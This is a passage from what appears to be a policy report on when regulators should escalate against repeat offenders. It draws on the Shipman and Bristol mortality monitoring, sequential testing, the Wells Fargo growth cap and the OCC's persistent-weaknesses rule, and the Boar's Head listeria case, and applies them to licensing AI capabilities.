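The earlier and better-known date is 1984. Spiegelhalter's *The Art of Statistics* compares Shipman with other local family doctors, using a threshold so strict that an ordinary doctor would have a one-in-a-million chance of ever crossing it. Shipman would have crossed it that year, by which time he had signed 105 death certificates for older patients, when 59.2 were expected. Spiegelhalter estimates that prosecuting him then could have saved about 175 lives. But Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*,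 concede that Shipman was detectable "only theoretically", because data on family doctors' death rates had never been available.

### False alarms

Testing one suspect is much easier than monitoring all of Britain's 25,000 or so family doctors. Suppose an authority had tested every doctor each year and flagged any whose death toll would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. It would have flagged Shipman in 1979, when he had 40 deaths against an expected 25.3, but also about 1,300 innocent doctors in every round of testing. Repeated testing makes this worse, because an ordinary significance test is certain to flag a normal doctor eventually. A sequential test avoids that problem by including all the repeated tests in its error rate, and a stricter threshold can allow for the number of doctors.

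But some doctors have high death rates for innocent reasons, and no alarm threshold will exclude them. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tried a related method on 1,009 family doctors, and 33, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. Poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the others. Spiegelhalter and Best show only 12 alarms among the same doctors, presumably because they used a different threshold. A later pilot immediately picked out a doctor with a higher death rate than Shipman's. He worked in a south-coast town with many retirement homes and tried to let his patients die at home instead of in hospital.

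The Bristol inquiry examined the statistics and the quality of care separately. The BRI Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services* established that Bristol differed from other centres and ruled out some explanations, but did not explain the difference. Other experts judged the quality of care from a sample of case notes.

England has since used alarms of this kind to monitor its hospitals. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could follow some 200,000 series of deaths at once and produced about 30 alerts a quarter. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examines 204 alerts from a similar system, 154 of which the regulator pursued. Hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of those 154 cases,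 and thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%. The 69% is weaker evidence for the alerts than it appears, because a careful reader of two dozen sets of medical notes will usually find something to improve, the hospitals were investigating themselves, and nobody reviewed a comparison group of cases without an alert.

The regulator pursued 44% of alerts from hospitals with a previous alert for the same condition within a year, compared with 79% of the rest. That seems backwards for a system meant to find patterns, although the regulator may already have been looking into some of these hospitals, and repeat alerts led to the discovery of problems with care less often. The system was also slow. The letter telling a hospital that it had crossed the threshold came a median of 15 weeks afterwards.

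Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where the regulator later found sustained excess deaths, had been triggering alerts since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records, and the regulator did not begin investigating until March 2008. An alert is a good reason to inspect quickly, but it does not by itself justify withdrawing a permission.

### How the test works

Statisticians in Britain and the United States devised the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War to check the output of weapons factories. An authority using the test first picks one failure rate that it would accept and one that it would not. It then calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. Taking the ratio's logarithm lets the authority add up the evidence from each use instead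 of multiplying it.

The authority keeps a running total, raising an alarm if the total reaches an upper boundary and clearing the system if it reaches a lower one. While the total is between the two, the authority keeps watching. The boundaries depend on the chances of error the authority will tolerate. If α is the chance of raising an alarm about an acceptable system and β is the chance of clearing an unacceptable one, the upper boundary is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower is ln(β/(1 − α)).

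In an invented example, an authority will accept 1 dangerous failure per 10,000 uses of an AI capability but not 3, and it sets both error rates at 1%. A failure is three times as probable at the unacceptable rate, so each one adds ln 3 (about 1.10). A use without a failure is slightly more probable at the acceptable rate, so every 10,000 such uses subtract 2. The boundaries are ln 99 (about 4.60) and −4.60.

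Score = 1.10 × failures − 2 × (uses ÷ 10,000)

After 20,000 uses, seven failures give a score of 3.7, and an eighth raises it to 4.8 and triggers the alarm. An acceptable system would average two failures over that many uses, and an unacceptable one would average six. A system with no failures would reach the lower boundary after about 23,000 uses. On average, the test would take somewhat under 40,000 uses to detect a system failing at the unacceptable rate and about 50,000 to clear one failing at the acceptable rate. A popular chatbot could handle that many uses in minutes, so almost all the delay would come from the time it takes to notice the failures.

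Even with an error rate of 1%, about half of a test's alarms can be wrong if bad systems are rare. Suppose that one system in every hundred fails at the unacceptable rate and the other 99 at the acceptable rate. The test would almost always flag the bad system, and on average it would also flag about one of the 99 good ones. Under the earlier formula, an alarm with about a 50% chance of being right would only just justify revocation if the two kinds of mistake were equally harmful.

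With α at 1%, an authority watching 1,000 acceptable systems could expect about ten false alarms. Cutting α to 1 in 100,000 would nearly eliminate them, but it would also raise the upper boundary to 11.5, so reaching it after 20,000 uses would take fifteen failures instead of eight.

Good results can also hide a later decline, as Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues warn. If an authority keeps a running total with no lower limit, a system with 20,000 clean uses has a score of −4. It could then fail seven times in quick succession without raising an alarm. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, sets out the usual remedy, which is to stop the total from falling below zero. Five quick failures would then raise an alarm. However, this version never clears a system, and it will flag even a good one if it runs for long enough.

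A simpler calculation, the rule of three, is useful when there have been no failures. After *n* uses without a failure, an authority can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because at a failure rate of *p* the chance of *n* failure-free uses is roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. In the example, 10,000 failure-free uses rule out only rates above the unacceptable one, and it takes 30,000 to rule out rates above the acceptable one. A developer that repairs a fault and then reports a week without failures has shown very little unless it also reports the number of uses that week.

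### Applying the test to AI

The formula works for any repeated activity, but several of its assumptions fit AI less well. Each case in the table starts with the same eight reported failures in 20,000 uses and changes one fact. The alarm boundary is 4.6 throughout.

| What changes | New calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 failures, subtract 4 | 4.8 |
| Five failures came from one shared trick | 4 failures, subtract 4 | 0.4 |
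| There were really 40,000 uses | 8 failures, subtract 8 | 0.8 |
| A tenth of the uses were attacks, with an acceptable failure rate ten times higher | 8 failures, subtract 7.6 | 1.2 |
| People report only a quarter of failures | 8 failures, subtract 1 | 7.8 |
| An update halfway through wipes the record, including five failures | 3 failures, subtract 2 | 1.3 |

The test treats each failure as separate evidence. That is often wrong for AI, because once one user finds a wording that gets past a filter, others can copy it within hours. Counting that wording once, however many people use it, is fairer to the developer and resembles California's practice of counting a doctor's decisions. The authority would then have to set its acceptable and unacceptable rates in distinct faults too, so that it compares like with like. It should also count victims separately, because one fault can harm several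 people.

The number of uses matters just as much. If the system had been used about 67,000 times, the test would clear it despite the same eight failures. Waymo publishes its crash statistics with the miles its cars have driven, but many AI developers do not say how often people use a particular capability, even though they have the logs. An authority without the figure could reasonably assume the lowest plausible number of uses until the developer supplied a better one.

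Allowing for users who try to cause failures is more debatable. Statisticians make a similar allowance for surgeons by estimating each patient's risk of death. But a developer can make a system harder to abuse, whereas a surgeon cannot make patients healthier before they arrive. Resisting predictable abuse is also part of offering a system safely. Developers may also be too quick to blame their users. Some clinicians blamed Bristol's death rate on the mix of patients, but the inquiry's experts found that the mix could not explain it.

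If people report only a quarter of failures and the authority knows that share, six reports by 20,000 uses are enough to raise an alarm. A clean record becomes weaker evidence, so it reaches the lower boundary after about 92,000 uses instead of 23,000. A change in the share reported is more dangerous. If press coverage raised it from a quarter to three-quarters, an unchanged system would seem to fail three times as often, which is the difference the test is designed to detect.

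Biased searching can do similar damage. A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders after a criminologist put the chance of so many deaths during her shifts at one in 342 million. The Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022) reports that prominent statisticians blamed the figure on an unrealistic model, biased data collection and a mistake in combining results. A court later retried and acquitted her. An authority that searches hardest for failures at a developer it already distrusts could make the same kind of mistake.

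Updates are probably the hardest problem. A developer can argue that old failures belong to a model it has retired. If the count restarted with each update, and the developer released one every 10,000 uses, a capability that always failed at the unacceptable rate would raise an alarm in fewer than one version in ten. Never restarting the count would be unfair to the developer, because some updates do fix the fault. The chart for Shipman's practice fell after 1998, when a locum took over his patients, but a new model usually has far more in common with its predecessor than the locum had with Shipman.

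A sensible rule would keep old failures in the count until the developer had shown that the update fixes the problem and that the fix lasts. Old successes deserve less weight, because they are weak evidence about any fault the update may have introduced. Never letting the total fall below zero at least stops old successes from building up as credit.

### Choosing an acceptable failure rate

Even with these corrections, an authority still has to choose which failure rate to accept. If it doubled both rates in the example, to 2 and 6 per 10,000 uses, the eight failures would score only 0.8 and raise no alarm. For Shipman and Bristol, statisticians used the results of other doctors and hospitals as the standard. That works when most of the others are competent, but if only three or four companies offer a capability, all of them might be dangerous and none would stand out.

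Human performance is a reasonable standard for driving, but a machine that alters thousands of strangers' photographs in an hour has no obvious human equivalent. In such cases a legislature or an authority has to choose the failure rates for the test and justify them. It should do so before looking at the developer's record, because otherwise it can choose whichever rates give the answer it wants.

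It would also need different rates for different harms, since the formula gives a rude answer and a death the same weight. For a very serious harm, the acceptable rate might be 1 in 10 million uses and the unacceptable rate 3 in 10 million. Even a system with no failures would then need about 23 million uses to reach the lower boundary. If the only acceptable rate is zero, a single failure exceeds it, and the remaining questions are whether the failure happened and whether the developer has fixed it.

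## Banks: the persistent weaknesses rule and the Wells Fargo growth limit

American bank supervisors spend much of their time checking whether banks have really fixed their faults. Three federal agencies share the work. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and some of the banks themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many of the remaining banks. Examiners inspect banks regularly and have wide access to their records, so they often know about a weakness long before it does serious damage. It is harder to decide what to do with a bank that keeps promising to fix a weakness and doesn't.

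### Wells Fargo's growth limit

Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff hard to sell, and many opened accounts that customers had not asked for. WBK's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*, a law firm's summary, puts the number at roughly 1.5 million between 2011 and 2015. In September 2016 the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined the bank $185 million.

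On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing. According to its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without an effective company-wide system for managing all its main risks, and serious breakdowns did not reach the board as they should have. A legal commentary on JD Supra adds that the Fed was responding to the bank's "poor record of remediation" as well as the original abuses, and that it pointed to earlier orders from other regulators.

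The order capped the bank's total assets at their end-of-2017 level, which Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) gives as $1.95 trillion. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans. To have the limit lifted, it had to strengthen its board and risk management to the Fed's satisfaction, with outsiders reviewing both the plans and the results. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank was to replace four of them within the year. The Fed had never before limited a firm's overall growth, according to NPR's report for the radio station KAZU.

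Wells Fargo consented to all this, so the Fed never had to prove its case. If a bank refuses, the supervisor has to bring formal charges and hold a hearing, and the bank can appeal the final order in federal court. Most banks would rather consent, presumably because they need their supervisors' approval for many other things. An AI developer that needs few approvals would have more reason to contest an order.

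The limit lasted seven years and four months. On 3 June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Wells Fargo had met all the conditions for removing it. The Fed had reviewed the repairs and the outside assessments, then made its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management. It left the order's other provisions in force until the bank met the separate requirements for ending them.

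Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Barr had headed the Fed's bank supervision for nearly three of the years the limit was in force, so he was partly judging his own work.

### Whether revocation would have worked better

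Revocation would probably have been a mistake. Closing a bank with $1.95 trillion in assets would have disrupted the lives of millions of customers, including those the bank had cheated. By the earlier formula, a wrongful revocation would have done so much harm that the Fed would have needed to be almost certain revocation was justified. The bank's managers would have known this too, and might not have taken the threat seriously. A growth limit put most of the burden on shareholders and managers, and customers kept their accounts.

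The limit also became more expensive the longer it lasted. In 2018 Wells Fargo expected it to reduce that year's profit by up to $400 million, according to MediaPost's *Wells Fargo To Take A Hit On Growth*. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, the limit would have kept it about $98 billion smaller after one year and about $790 billion smaller after seven. The pressure on the bank rose without any new decision by the Fed. This is a useful protection against paralysis, because the limit would have stayed in place even if officials had lost interest in the case.

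But a growth limit does not stop misconduct. A bank can open thousands of false accounts without growing much, since most of them hold almost no money. In a letter about Wells Fargo, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed further trouble with regulators, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for not acting in investment clients' best interest. Penalties often come years after the conduct, so the list doesn't show how much of the misconduct happened while the limit was in force.

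It is also hard to say whether the growth limit lasted seven years because the test was demanding or because the supervisor was slow to apply it. In February 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) ended two other orders against Wells Fargo, both about mortgages, that dated from 2011. If a supervisor takes years to notice that a repair has worked, the delay helps neither customers nor the bank.

One case cannot show how much the limit contributed, since Wells Fargo also changed its chief executive and faced orders from other agencies. Still, the limit gave the bank a strong reason to fix its problems while letting it stay in business. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the bank's shares surged when the Fed lifted the limit, so investors evidently thought the limit still mattered.

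An authority could similarly freeze the number of people who can use an AI developer's faulty capability. This would hurt a fast-growing developer much sooner than the growth limit hurt Wells Fargo. If use was doubling every six months, the developer would forgo 5% growth in about two weeks, and in three months it would forgo as much growth, proportionally, as the bank in the example did in seven years. A freeze makes sense only if the authority can tolerate the present level of harm while the developer works on a fix. If the capability is already hurting people badly, the authority should restrict the capability itself.

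### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

The Fed acted late against Wells Fargo. It had not yet taken firm action against Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, when that bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion.

Barr led the Fed's review of the failure, published that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. A finding is a written notice of a weakness the bank must correct. Examiners had found problems with the bank's governance, its exposure to rising interest rates, and its plans for raising cash if depositors left. According to the review, supervisors did not do enough to make the bank fix these problems quickly. They were still preparing an informal agreement with the bank when it collapsed.

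This is a fairly clear case of paralysis, but not a pure one, because the review also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. They knew about the individual weaknesses but did not put them together in time, and more findings would not have helped much.

The figure of 31 is a simple count, so it gives an out-of-date policy document the same weight as a danger that could destroy the bank. Silicon Valley Bank had also grown very quickly and moved to a larger team of examiners, who would naturally find more. Comparing it with similar banks helps, as comparing Shipman with other family doctors did, but how long the serious findings had been open is probably more informative than the total. A rule that forced a decision once a serious finding had been open for, say, six months would at least have made someone explain why the Fed was still waiting.

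### Capital levels that trigger action

Congress had already written a rule of this kind based on a different measure. In the 1980s supervisors let many failing savings institutions stay open while their losses grew, and in 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action. It depends on a bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. As it falls, the bank drops into lower categories, each of which adds restrictions to those of the category above. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023), a manual for the agency's examiners, lists the main consequences.

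| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What the category adds |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No payouts that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits that the bank obtains through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | Limits on growth, acquisitions and new business; a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one stronger step, such as raising capital or replacing directors |
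| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless the OCC and FDIC agree that something else would work better |

The percentages are for the simplest ratio. Regulators also use ratios that account for how risky the bank's assets are, and the last category uses a slightly different measure of capital, called tangible equity. In receivership, the FDIC takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up.

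If a bank with $100 million in assets and $5 million in capital loses $2.2 million on bad loans, it has $97.8 million in assets and $2.8 million in capital left. Its ratio of capital to assets falls from 5% to about 2.9%, which drops it from the top capital category to the fourth. The OCC then has to restrict the bank without first deciding whether its managers are incompetent or unlucky.

The rule leaves regulators little room to stall or act arbitrarily, but it works only if a bank's capital falls before the danger becomes acute. Rising interest rates had cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, but accounting rules let the bank leave most of that loss out of its official capital, so it counted as well capitalised until shortly before it failed. The fake customer accounts at Wells Fargo had also barely affected its capital.

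An AI authority that wanted automatic triggers would have the same problem of choosing a measure. The rate of dangerous failures per use would be better than any financial measure, if the authority could get the usage figures.

### The persistent weaknesses rule of 2023

On 25 May 2023, eleven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the OCC adopted a policy for banks with long-running weaknesses, whatever their capital. It put the policy in an appendix to its enforcement manual. A bank could count as having "persistent weaknesses" in any of three ways:

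- it had poor ratings for more than three years, either overall or for its management, or at least three poor assessments of how it managed particular risks;
- it failed to carry out, in good time, everything that a formal order required;
- it had multiple enforcement actions against it, new or outstanding, within three years.

Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and a 3 or worse counted as poor. The policy applied mainly to large or complex banks, although the OCC could extend it to any bank it supervised.

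The OCC presumed that it should take further and increasingly severe action against a bank whose weaknesses continued, recurred or grew for a prolonged period, particularly if the bank had made too little progress. It might first limit the bank's growth, activities or dividends, or require the bank to hold more capital or spend more on fixing the weaknesses. If those measures failed, the OCC could make the bank shrink, sell subsidiaries or lines of business, or leave some markets. Michael Hsu, who then ran the agency, promised "proportionate, fair, and appropriate consequences" in an announcement by the OCC (2023).

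The presumption put pressure on officials as well as banks. An official who wanted to give a bank another chance would have had to explain why, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could delay action without giving a reason. But the appendix did not make escalation automatic. The OCC promised only to consider the most severe measures, so the policy fell between prompt corrective action and complete discretion.

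The third way a bank could qualify as having persistent weaknesses was the least sound, because it counted the OCC's actions rather than the bank's failures. If the agency issued two orders about one weakness, the bank could qualify immediately. A bank that was steadily working through two old orders could also qualify. California avoids a similar problem with doctors by asking whether the second failure involved a separate breach, and the OCC could have applied the same test to its orders.

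The second way was much better evidence. A bank that has been formally ordered to make specific repairs by a deadline, and still hasn't finished, has shown something about its ability or willingness to repair itself. An AI authority could use the same test without estimating any failure rates, as long as its original order was specific enough for everyone to agree whether the developer had carried it out.

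### Verification and validation

The 2023 manual also required two checks before a repair counted. Verification meant checking the bank's documents to confirm that it had made the required changes, and validation meant confirming that the changes worked and would last. The OCC marked an article of an order "in compliance" only after both checks, and otherwise marked it "not in compliance".

Progress or a good-faith effort was not enough for a bank to pass an article of the order, because a partly built control can let through the same abuses as before. Even a bank that had made every change stayed out of compliance until enough time had gone by to show that the changes lasted. An article that had passed could also fail later, for as long as the order was in force.

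A bank's failure to comply with a formal order normally counted as an unsafe practice in itself. The OCC made an exception if the bank's repair only needed more time to be assessed, though the bank still had to wait for that assessment.

The distinction applies well to AI. Suppose an authority orders the developer of a voice-cloning tool to stop it from imitating people without their consent, and the developer adds a consent check. The authority verifies the repair by confirming that the check runs on every request. To validate it, the authority has people try to get around the check, and keeps monitoring the tool as real users find new ways around it. The rule of three gives a minimum number of failure-free uses, but a popular tool could reach 30,000 uses in minutes, before anyone had tried hard to beat the new check. The authority should therefore require a minimum period as well as a minimum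 number of uses.

The OCC and the FDIC complained when explaining their 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) that they had often kept findings open long after a bank had completed its repairs, because examiners wanted proof that the repairs would last. They thought this increased the number of open findings and distracted the bank's board. The complaint has some merit, because the 2023 manual told examiners to plan the timing of their follow-up work but did not say how long a repair had to last before they should accept it.

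### The reversal of August 2026

The OCC replaced the manual on 27 August 2026 and deleted the appendix on persistent weaknesses, as it confirmed in a bulletin to banks (OCC, 2026). The new manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (OCC, 2026), is more lenient at nearly every stage.

| Stage | May 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness lasting for years | Presumption of increasingly severe action | No special policy |
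| Choice of measure | Often a presumption in favour of formal action | The least intervention reasonably necessary for the repair |
| Checking a repair | It works and will last | It works; examiners rely heavily on a satisfactory internal audit |
| Ending an order | Full compliance, with limited exceptions | "Substantial compliance" |

The OCC kept the power to take any lawful action at any time, and it still expects to act sooner against large banks. One sensible change is that examiners must now make their first check within 120 days, down from 180, where an order does not require the bank to submit a plan. Ending an order once the bank has met its essential requirements also seems reasonable, since a trivial omission is a poor reason to keep an order in force. But examiners decide what counts as essential, and an examiner under pressure to close a case can dismiss whatever is unfinished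 as minor.

The change to validation is more worrying. If the OCC rates a bank's internal audit as satisfactory, examiners must substantially rely on its work when they check whether a repair works. An internal auditor knows the bank well and can test far more than a visiting examiner, but the auditor works for the bank, and a long history of failed repairs puts the bank's own assurances in doubt. The Fed required an outside review of Wells Fargo and then made its own assessment.

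Neither manual has the force of law, so the OCC could drop the policy on persistent weaknesses after 39 months without asking Congress. Prompt corrective action remained in force because it is in a statute. A large bank with four years of poor ratings faced a presumption of harsher action in July 2026 and none in September, though nothing about the bank had changed. This is somewhat arbitrary, even if each policy was reasonable when the OCC adopted it.

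The accompanying OCC and FDIC rule, which took effect on 2 November, narrows what the agencies can call an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for acting against a bank. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if continued, to materially harm them or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Breaking the law remains a separate ground for action.

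The agencies said that "likely" means more than merely possible, but refused to specify how probable. They also declined to set a burden of proof, and instead require examiners to rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning". This is a weak safeguard because nearly every examiner would claim to meet it.

A few commenters on the proposal did not want a single act to count as a "practice". The agencies replied that the distinction is largely academic, because one event can easily be described as several. Buying a bad portfolio of loans, for example, could be counted as one decision or hundreds. Patterns still matter for violations of law, where the agencies consider how many violations there were and how long they went on.

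The OCC's main reason for the changes was that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould argued in an OCC statement (2026) that examiners and banks should prioritize material financial risks and substantive violations of law over "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The agency also expects banks to save more than $100 million a year because it will issue fewer findings. It concedes that the narrower standard for findings could delay the discovery of some risks, but considers this unlikely.

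Critics think this is the likely result. Better Markets (2025), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the proposed rule. It argued that poor policies and controls are early signs of financial trouble, and that by the time serious harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. It also pointed out that the agencies based their definition on a 1966 standard that referred to "possible consequences", not likely ones. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFREF Opposes Trump Administration Efforts to Weaken Bank Supervision* (2025) makes a similar case about risks that are still emerging. The agencies answered that the link between poor procedures and later losses had not been demonstrated and did not match their experience.

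Neither side offered much evidence on that point. Better Markets overstated its case when it called future crises "a certainty" under the proposal, and in its own account of past crises, supervisors missed the danger even when they were trying to catch it early. But it is right about unlikely disasters. Suppose an imprudent practice has a 5% chance of costing a large bank $10 billion, which would hurt the bank badly but not bring it down. The expected loss is $500 million, so a $50 million repair is well worth ordering. Yet a 5% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so the practice would probably not count as unsafe. Examiners might still be able to issue a finding, which has a lower threshold, but under the rule, ignoring a finding is not in itself an unsafe practice.

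Both sides also cite Silicon Valley Bank's failure as support. The agencies say it shows that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks, and that their new standard for findings would have let examiners challenge the bank in 2022, when a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. That may be true, but examiners had already found many of the bank's weaknesses under the old standard. They lacked a reason to escalate quickly, and the OCC has just deleted its presumption in favour of doing so. That deletion would not have affected Silicon Valley Bank directly, because the OCC did not supervise it. The Fed did not join the new rule, but it has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

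Wells Fargo is a harder test for the new definition. The $185 million fine was less than 1% of the bank's annual profit at the time, so opening 1.5 million false accounts might not have looked like material harm to its finances. Regulators could still have acted on the accounts as violations of law, and the agencies say they will use a lower threshold for large banks and may look at a single line of business. But regulators would have found it harder to make the bank fix the weak management behind the abuses before anyone could prove a violation. The definition mainly covers harm to the bank and the insurance fund, which makes sense for a rule meant to keep banks solvent. It would be a poor model for AI, because a developer can injure many people and stay financially healthy.

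## Food plants and tobacco shops: violations with and without a counting rule

Food and tobacco regulators worry about harm to customers, not about the seller's finances. Two American agencies use opposite methods to decide when a seller has broken the rules too often. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), can shut down a plant for repeated violations, but no rule sets the number required. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban a shop from selling tobacco after five violations. FSIS let a dirty plant in Virginia keep running until people had died from eating its liverwurst. Under the FDA's rule, a petrol station lost three weeks of tobacco sales a year and a half after its last known offence.

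### What inspectors found at Jarratt

Boar's Head made ham, hot dogs and liverwurst at its plant in Jarratt, Virginia. An American meat plant needs a federal grant of inspection to operate, so the grant works much like a licence. The Jarratt plant had held one since 1984. State inspectors carried out the daily inspections there on the federal government's behalf.

USDA's *Noncompliance Report* (2024) lists 69 violations at the plant between 1 August 2023 and 2 August 2024. In one of the first, the company's quality staff had checked a department and released it at 6:10 a.m. A government inspector arrived about five minutes later and found faults.

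FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that inspectors repeatedly found meat and fat from the previous day on equipment, water dripping onto exposed meat, and cracks and holes that could hold moisture. These conditions help *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that survives refrigeration and can kill people who eat contaminated food. Customers eat deli meat without cooking it. FSIS lets plants treat the finished product or add something that slows the bacterium's growth, but Jarratt relied on cleaning alone, so a dirty surface was more dangerous there than at a plant with a second safeguard.

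Without the number of checks at Jarratt, we can't tell from the 69 violations whether the plant was worse than average. FSIS's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* records 22,338 violations in 1,922,534 checks nationwide in the last three months of 2024, a rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, a plant with about 5,900 checks in a year would be expected to have 69 violations. The list also runs three weeks into the outbreak investigation, when inspectors had more reason to look hard. The kind of violation is better evidence than the number, because the same faults kept recurring, and those faults let listeria grow.

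### The powers FSIS had

Federal regulations let FSIS suspend inspection immediately if a plant has shipped contaminated food, or is so dirty that its products would become contaminated. Without inspectors, the plant has to stop. For "multiple or recurring" violations, FSIS normally has to warn the plant first and give it a chance to comply. The formal letters are a Notice of Intended Enforcement and a Notice of Suspension (FSIS, 2026). The regulations don't specify how many violations count as "multiple".

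FSIS had assessed the whole plant in 2022. *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*, by Marler, a lawyer for food-poisoning victims, quotes the final paragraph of that assessment. In it, FSIS warned that the violations could affect the plant's ability to produce safe food if they were not adequately addressed, and ended with "No follow up visit is necessary." Inspection reports going back at least two years also indicated that conditions could pose an "imminent threat" to food safety, according to the Star Tribune's *USDA launches an internal investigation into the deadly Boar's Head outbreak*.

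The main reason FSIS didn't escalate was that inspectors handled each violation separately. They recorded it, made the plant restore sanitary conditions and moved on. The FSIS review concedes that inspectors should also consider whether repeated violations indicate a wider failure, and that they need the training and tools to do so. In a text included in Marler's *Senator Blumenthal ups pressure on FSIS to explain Boar's Head Listeria Outbreak*, Senator Richard Blumenthal more bluntly criticized weak enforcement despite a clear pattern. He also noted that the company claimed to have taken corrective action after the violations.

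The company's claim and the senator's complaint can both be true. A plant that cleans the same machine after each of ten violations can record ten successful corrections without solving the underlying problem. In the bank supervisors' terms, inspectors verified the repairs, but nobody validated them.

This was paralysis, at least from 2022, because by then an official had looked at the violations together and seen the danger. In July 2024, when FSIS was already investigating an outbreak, it reviewed six months of the plant's data but still recorded "No enforcement" and began another assessment (FSIS, 2024). That decision is easier to defend than the one in 2022, because the illnesses still had only a possible link to deli meat.

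### The outbreak and the suspension

FSIS opened its outbreak investigation on 12 July 2024. On 25 July, Maryland's health department confirmed listeria in an unopened package of Jarratt liverwurst, and FSIS suspended the liverwurst line the same day. Four days later, genetic tests matched the liverwurst to the outbreak. FSIS also found listeria on a pallet jack that had moved through both the raw and the ready-to-eat areas. Stopping only the liverwurst line no longer made sense, because the contamination did not seem confined to it, and FSIS then suspended every line.

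According to Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, FSIS knew of 34 illnesses and two deaths when it wrote its first suspension notice. By the end of the outbreak in November, 61 people in 19 states had fallen ill, 60 had been hospitalized and 10 had died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant in September. Nobody can say how many people an earlier suspension would have saved, because it isn't clear when the outbreak strain entered the plant.

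Laboratory tests would have been a poor substitute for judgment about the dirt. FSIS took 81 samples at the plant on 24 and 25 July, and only the one from the pallet jack was positive. All 20 meat samples were negative. By the rule of three, 20 negative samples exclude only contamination rates above about 15%, and a much lower rate could kill people when a plant ships millions of pounds.

Boar's Head said its listeria controls followed FSIS regulations and long-standing industry practice, but acknowledged that they had not prevented the outbreak. If the controls did comply, meeting the industry's ordinary standard was not enough to protect customers. Industry practice also doesn't excuse the dripping water and old meat, which broke existing rules.

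### Reviews, reforms and reopening

Blumenthal (2024) asked USDA's inspector general (OIG) to investigate how the department had handled the violations. The inspector general opened a review but doesn't appear to have published any findings. The public safety section of USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers only dogfighting, cockfighting and similar cases. Six months earlier, USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) described a review of an unrelated FSIS programme for interstate shipments. The main official account is therefore the one FSIS wrote about itself.

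FSIS has made several sensible changes. Inspectors now check specific listeria risks every week at all plants that make ready-to-eat meat, and they are to be trained to recognise systemic problems. If an assessment finds such a problem, a supervisor must make a follow-up visit. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) announced a pilot in which inspectors swab surfaces whenever they take product samples. Beach (2026) reports in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* that the agency will extend the pilot nationwide between January and March 2027 but has not published its results. Inspectors will take four swabs each time, two from surfaces that touch food and two from other surfaces.

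Most of these changes give FSIS more information, though it already had plenty at Jarratt. District offices and supervisors will review the weekly results and decide whether a problem warrants action, so they will still have to judge how many recurrences are too many.

The plant reopened in February 2026. Federal inspectors have replaced the state ones, and USDA promised 90 days of heightened monitoring, according to Food Safety Magazine. Ninety days is a short test for a plant whose faults recurred over at least two years.

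### How the FDA counts to five

Federal law bars shops from selling tobacco to anyone under 21 and requires them to check customers' ages with photo ID. The FDA checks compliance by sending in underage buyers with an inspector. It can fine a shop that fails. After "repeated violations" it can seek a no-tobacco-sale order, which stops the shop from selling tobacco but not other goods, much as an AI developer might lose permission to offer one capability but keep the rest.

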